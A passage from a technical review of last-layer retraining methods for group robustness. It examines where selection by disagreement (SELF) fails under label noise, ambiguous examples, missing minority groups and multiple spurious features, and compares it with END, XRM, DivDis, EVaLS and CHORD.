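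If group balance explains SELF's advantage, the three sets should give about the same accuracy. If disagreement also picks better examples, the set it selects should give higher accuracy than the random set. Repeating the random selection with different group counts would measure how group balance affects accuracy under finetuning. The ablation measured this only for retraining.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the images in Just Train Twice's error set with random ones from the same groups. Accuracy barely changed, which favors the balance explanation. But they trained a whole network on the full training set, and a last layer finetuned on a few hundred examples could be more sensitive to which examples are used.

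The experiment would need more than the three runs per method that LaBonte and colleagues used. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of four points, detecting a four-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per rule. That many runs is practical if they share a few trained networks, because each run finetunes only the last layer for 250 steps.

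## Where selection by disagreement fails

The standard benchmarks suit SELF because most of their class labels are correct, the pool always contains some minority examples, and half of the validation set has group labels for tuning. Other datasets may lack any of these, and may also have a second spurious feature or many ambiguous examples.

### Wrong class labels

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* tests the misclassification version of SELF, which selects the examples with the highest loss. The researchers took networks trained on correct labels, randomly flipped a share of the class labels in one half of the validation set, and ran SELF on that half. They kept the correct labels in the other half for tuning. They also tried neighbor voting as a remedy, giving each example the most common label among its nearest neighbors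 in feature space before running SELF. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random draws of the noise.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SELF (errors) | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| | with neighbor voting | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| CelebA | SELF (errors) | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| | with neighbor voting | 83.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
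| CivilComments | SELF (errors) | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| | with neighbor voting | 60.7 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Colored digits | SELF (errors) | 92.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| | with neighbor voting | 91.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |

The collapse on Waterbirds follows from how many apparent errors are really labeling mistakes. Suppose a two-class network misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the pool and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong at random. Among the examples whose label contradicts the prediction, the share with a wrong label is

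$$\frac{\eta(1-e)}{\eta(1-e) + (1-\eta)e}$$

ERM gets about 10% of the Waterbirds pool wrong, so with 10% label noise, half of the apparent errors are images the network classifies correctly. SELF then keeps the apparent errors with the highest loss, which are mostly confident, correct predictions with a flipped label. Finetuning on these pushes the last layer to reverse its correct predictions.

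Label noise should harm selection by disagreement less than it harms methods that use labels to select examples. If labeling mistakes are random, 10% noise in the pool means about 10% noise in the selected set. SELF still finetunes on the wrong labels, but they do less damage when the network is uncertain. If the noise rate is $\eta$ and the network assigns probability $p$ to an example's true class, the average push toward that class is $(1-\eta)(1-p) - \eta p = 1 - \eta - p$. At 10% noise this is positive for any $p$ below 0.9, so the noise weakens the finetuning on uncertain inputs without reversing it. The experiments above did not test this prediction, and it is probably too optimistic, because people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones and disagreement tends to select ambiguous images.

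Neighbor voting needs a label for every example in the pool, which would lose the main saving from selecting by disagreement. A cheaper remedy is to have three people label each selected example. If each person independently mislabels 10% of examples, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Methods that use group labels are also vulnerable to noise. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found that with only 5% noise in the training data, their method, which doesn't use group labels, outperformed leading methods that do.

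### Selecting from the training set

Selecting from the training set would avoid the cost of new labels, but disagreement would no longer be protected against label noise, because a network may have memorized the wrong labels by the end of training. For example, if an ordinary landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", an early network might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.03, and a final network that has memorized the label might give it 0.98, for a total variation distance of 0.95. A real waterbird on land that goes from 0.15 to 0.98 scores only 0.83.

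If 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were flipped, about 456 majority images would be mislabeled, and only 216 minority images would still be labeled correctly. The other 24 minority images would have labels that match their backgrounds, so the network could fit them early and disagreement would miss them.

Memorization also interferes with selection by uncertainty, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*. When a network starts to fit the wrong labels late in training, the entropy of its predictions on those examples rises. Their method, END, counters this by training the selecting network with the loss $2 - 2p$ instead of cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labeled class. With two classes, the gradient of the new loss with respect to the score has size $2p(1-p)$. At $p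 = 0.01$ this is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so the network learns little from a label that contradicts a confident prediction. END also penalizes overconfidence and averages predictions over several snapshots of the training run. It then adds copies of the most uncertain examples to the training set and trains a second network on it.

Oh and colleagues also proved, for a linear model with many independent features, that the most uncertain examples contain no more label noise than the data as a whole, while high-loss examples contain more. The proof relies mainly on the fact that flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels multiplies every regression weight by $1 - 2\eta$, which makes all predictions less confident but leaves their ranking unchanged.

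When 30% label noise was added to Waterbirds, END's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.8%, while Just Train Twice's fell from 84.6% to 2.7%. On CelebA, END's fell from 82.6% to 77.8% and Just Train Twice's from 82.2% to 15.1%. These results support selecting examples without using their labels when the labels are noisy, but only with END's special training. When Oh and colleagues removed END's new loss and confidence penalty, the selected examples overlapped with the mislabeled ones. SELF trains its networks with ordinary cross-entropy.

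### Ambiguous majority examples

Disagreement also selects majority examples that are hard to classify, because random fluctuations between checkpoints affect uncertain predictions the most. A waterbird on water, half hidden by reeds, can therefore score higher than a waterbird on land that both networks confidently misclassify.

When the minority group is rare, even a small share of ambiguous examples in the rest of the pool can outnumber it. The CelebA pool has about 91 blond men. If 2% of the other faces, or 197 images, have hair of an unclear color and score as high as the blond men, a selection that includes all of both groups is only 32% blond men. Averaging the scores over several training runs would reduce their random variation, but ambiguous images would still score highly.

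False positives like these waste labels, though they may not reduce accuracy. SELF did well on CelebA even though 98% of the set it selected were faces from outside the minority group.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, make a similar criticism of errors, losses and gradients as signals, because all of them mix reliance on spurious features with label noise and the difficulty of the task. Their method, CHORD, looks for minority candidates in the features of several pretrained networks as well as those of the network it is correcting:

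1. In each network's features, mark the examples that lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. This splits each class into two parts.
2. In the features of the network being corrected, learn a transformation that shrinks the difference between the two parts.
3. Keep a marked example only if it was also an outlier in the original features and the transformation moves it back to its labeled class.
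4. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of kept examples and ordinary ones, drawing more often on examples that several networks support.

Step 3 should exclude many mislabeled examples. If an ordinary landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", removing the influence of the background still leaves a landbird.

CHORD reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 84.3% when it used only the original network's features. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when random splits replaced those from the pretrained networks, so the gain doesn't come just from adding more candidates. SELF's original results are lower on CelebA (83.9%) and MultiNLI (70.7%, compared with 75.3% for CHORD). However, Li and colleagues didn't run SELF themselves, and CHORD needs a class label for every validation example.

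### No minority examples

If the pool has no minority examples, SELF selects $n$ majority ones. LaBonte and colleagues expect their methods to do worse on such data.

Disagreement can fail to distinguish minority examples if the training set has none, even when the set being ranked does. Suppose the background always matches the bird during training, and the network relies more and more on the background without learning anything about the bird. Between two checkpoints, its probability of the correct class might rise from 0.95 to 0.99 for a waterbird on water and fall from 0.05 to 0.01 for a waterbird on land. The total variation distance between the checkpoints' predictions is 0.04 for both images, so ranking by disagreement can't separate them. Pretrained networks may do better because they often pick up some information about the bird anyway.

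Other methods handle this case by training networks to disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from the observation that if every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, an animal classifier and a background classifier fit the data equally well. Labeled data of this kind can't show which one is right, even if someone collects more of it. Their method, DivDis, finds both classifiers first and then chooses between them:

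1. Train one network with two last layers, called heads, so that both fit the labeled data.
2. At the same time, make the heads' predictions as independent as possible on unlabeled data that includes cows on sand and camels on grass.
3. Label the few unlabeled inputs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

Step 2 minimizes the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$:

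$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_1)\,p(\hat{y}_2)\big)$$

If the unlabeled data have equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, an animal head and a background head have zero mutual information, because knowing one prediction doesn't help predict the other. Two identical heads have the maximum, $\ln 2$, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues don't simply maximize disagreement because opposite heads can rely on the same feature.

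The DivDis experiments normally used 16 labels in step 3, though one was sometimes enough. On data where the spurious feature always matched the label, DivDis with four labels outperformed two finetuning methods that used 128.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train two separate networks one after the other. The second has to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled data from outside the training distribution. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities of the same class, the penalty for agreeing is

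$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

If the first network predicts a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also predicts 0.9 and 0.20 when it predicts 0.1. To disagree, the second network has to learn another feature that fits the training labels.

Both methods need unlabeled examples in which the two features predict different labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that both do worse than other methods when the training set contains some minority examples, which is the case SELF was built for. DivDis uses its labels to choose between two trained classifiers, whereas SELF uses its labels to adjust one.

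### Tuning without group labels

LaBonte and colleagues tuned SELF with group labels, but they report that it is robust to using only 1% of those labels and keeps more of its performance than DFR does when labels are very scarce.

One percent is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 faces on CelebA. If the 99 faces are a random sample, there is a 40% chance that none of them is a blond man, and if only one is, the accuracy for that group can only be 0% or 100%. These samples are too small to measure worst-group accuracy properly. The good results from tuning on them therefore suggest that most of SELF's settings work about equally well, or that rejecting settings with poor accuracy on the other groups is enough to rule out the bad ones.

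Other methods, such as Just Train Twice, depend more on tuning with group labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that tuning is unreliable even with group labels if the validation set has too few minority examples. They used small datasets whose validation data were as skewed as the training data, which is closer to many real problems than the Waterbirds validation set. SpRAy, which infers groups by clustering explanations of the network's predictions, also performed poorly when the imbalance was severe.

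Ghaznavi and colleagues tune EVaLS without any group labels. They use an existing algorithm to split the validation data into two "environments" in which the ERM network's predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible. They then divide each environment by class and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing set. The sets don't have to match the real groups, as long as they contain different shares of minority examples.

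| Tuning of EVaLS | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| With group labels | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |
| With inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |

The loss from giving up group labels is small on these datasets, but on CivilComments and MultiNLI the algorithm barely separates the groups. The minority share among toxic comments differs by only 0.8 percentage points between the two environments, compared with an average of 28.7 points on the datasets with strong spurious correlations. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore don't apply this version of EVaLS to the text datasets.

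*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, XRM, that also avoids group labels. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM is likely to replace the example's label with that wrong prediction. With two classes, the chance is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, so it is 80% at $p = 0.9$. Each network then trains on labels that increasingly reflect the other's mistakes, which makes both rely more on the spurious feature. XRM uses the settings that flip the most labels, and puts every example that either network misclassifies into the inferred minority.

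New networks trained to do well on every group inferred by XRM averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy over the four standard datasets, compared with 80.6% with human group labels. The inferred groups were less useful for balancing the data by discarding examples, which gave 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% with human labels. XRM probably also has trouble with label noise, since a mislabeled majority example looks like a confident mistake.

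Either XRM or the EVaLS approach could supply the groups for tuning SELF, though neither paper tries this. XRM would need a second round of training, while the EVaLS approach uses only the existing network.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

All these methods assume that networks learn the spurious feature more easily than the core one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on colored digits, where color is easier to learn than shape. They built pairs of datasets with the same training distribution, making shape the core feature in one and color in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

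| Shape matches label in training | Color matches label in training | Core feature | ERM | XRM | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 85% | color | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | color | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM helps when shape is the core feature but does harm when the core feature is color, which is easier to learn. No method can determine from the training data alone which case applies, so the user has to know at least that the easier feature is the wrong one.

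Disagreement depends less on this assumption because it can find inputs on which two features conflict, whichever one is core. The labels of those inputs then determine which feature gains weight during finetuning. This works on Waterbirds because the bird always matches the label. In the first row of the table, however, color matches the label on 65% of the digits where color and shape conflict, so finetuning on those digits would still favor color even though shape is the core feature.

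### More than one spurious feature

Balancing the data for one spurious feature leaves any others in place. Ghaznavi and colleagues showed this with composite images. The top half of each image is an ordinary photograph that determines the class, and the bottom half is either a digit or an item of clothing, in red or green. They treated the kind of object in the bottom half as a known spurious feature, which matched the class 75% of the time, and its color as an unknown one.

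When color matched the class 95% of the time, DFR had a reported drop of 34.55% compared with a version that balanced both features. DFR had group labels only for the kind of object, so color still predicted the class in its reweighting set. EVaLS did better than DFR when its tuning used those labels, and best when it used no group labels. The gap between the two methods widened as the correlation between color and class grew stronger.

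The experiment didn't include SELF. The closest evidence that SELF also benefits from selecting without group labels is that it outperforms DFR on UrbanCars, another dataset with two spurious features.

Disagreement can miss conflicts with some spurious features. If the score in the theorem had a second spurious term, the change in score between checkpoints would depend only on the weights that changed. A network that relies on color equally at both checkpoints would show no extra disagreement on pictures with the wrong color. If the network shifted from color to the kind of object, the checkpoints would disagree most where those two features conflict with each other, and this would give little information about the photograph. The worst group is also much rarer with two spurious features. If the features are independent given the class, only 1.25% of the pictures conflict with both.

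CHORD gives some evidence that one correction can help with several groupings at once. Li and colleagues applied it to a network that recognizes emotions in speech and measured worst-group accuracy under five groupings by sex, race and age. Worst-group accuracy rose under all five, from an average of 59.6% to 67.0%, without labels for any of these attributes.

### Models and checkpoints

LaBonte and colleagues tested SELF only on ResNet-50 and BERT, with two or three classes. Other architectures also have low worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer by ERM on CelebA and got a worst-group accuracy of 39.7%, which CHORD raised to 87.4%. But CHORD uses only the final network, so this result doesn't show whether a vision transformer's predictions change during training in a way that helps SELF.

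SELF also needs an early checkpoint from the same training run, but many published models come with only their final weights. EVaLS, DFR and AFR need only the final network, which Ghaznavi and colleagues present as an advantage. The dropout version of SELF shares this advantage.

The method would need changes for some newer models. A vision-language model can classify images by comparing them with written descriptions, without training on the task, in which case there is no early checkpoint from that training to use. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so a user would first have to decide which outputs to compare and what counts as a group. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that large language models could benefit from retraining the last layer with balanced classes, but their experiments don't include one.
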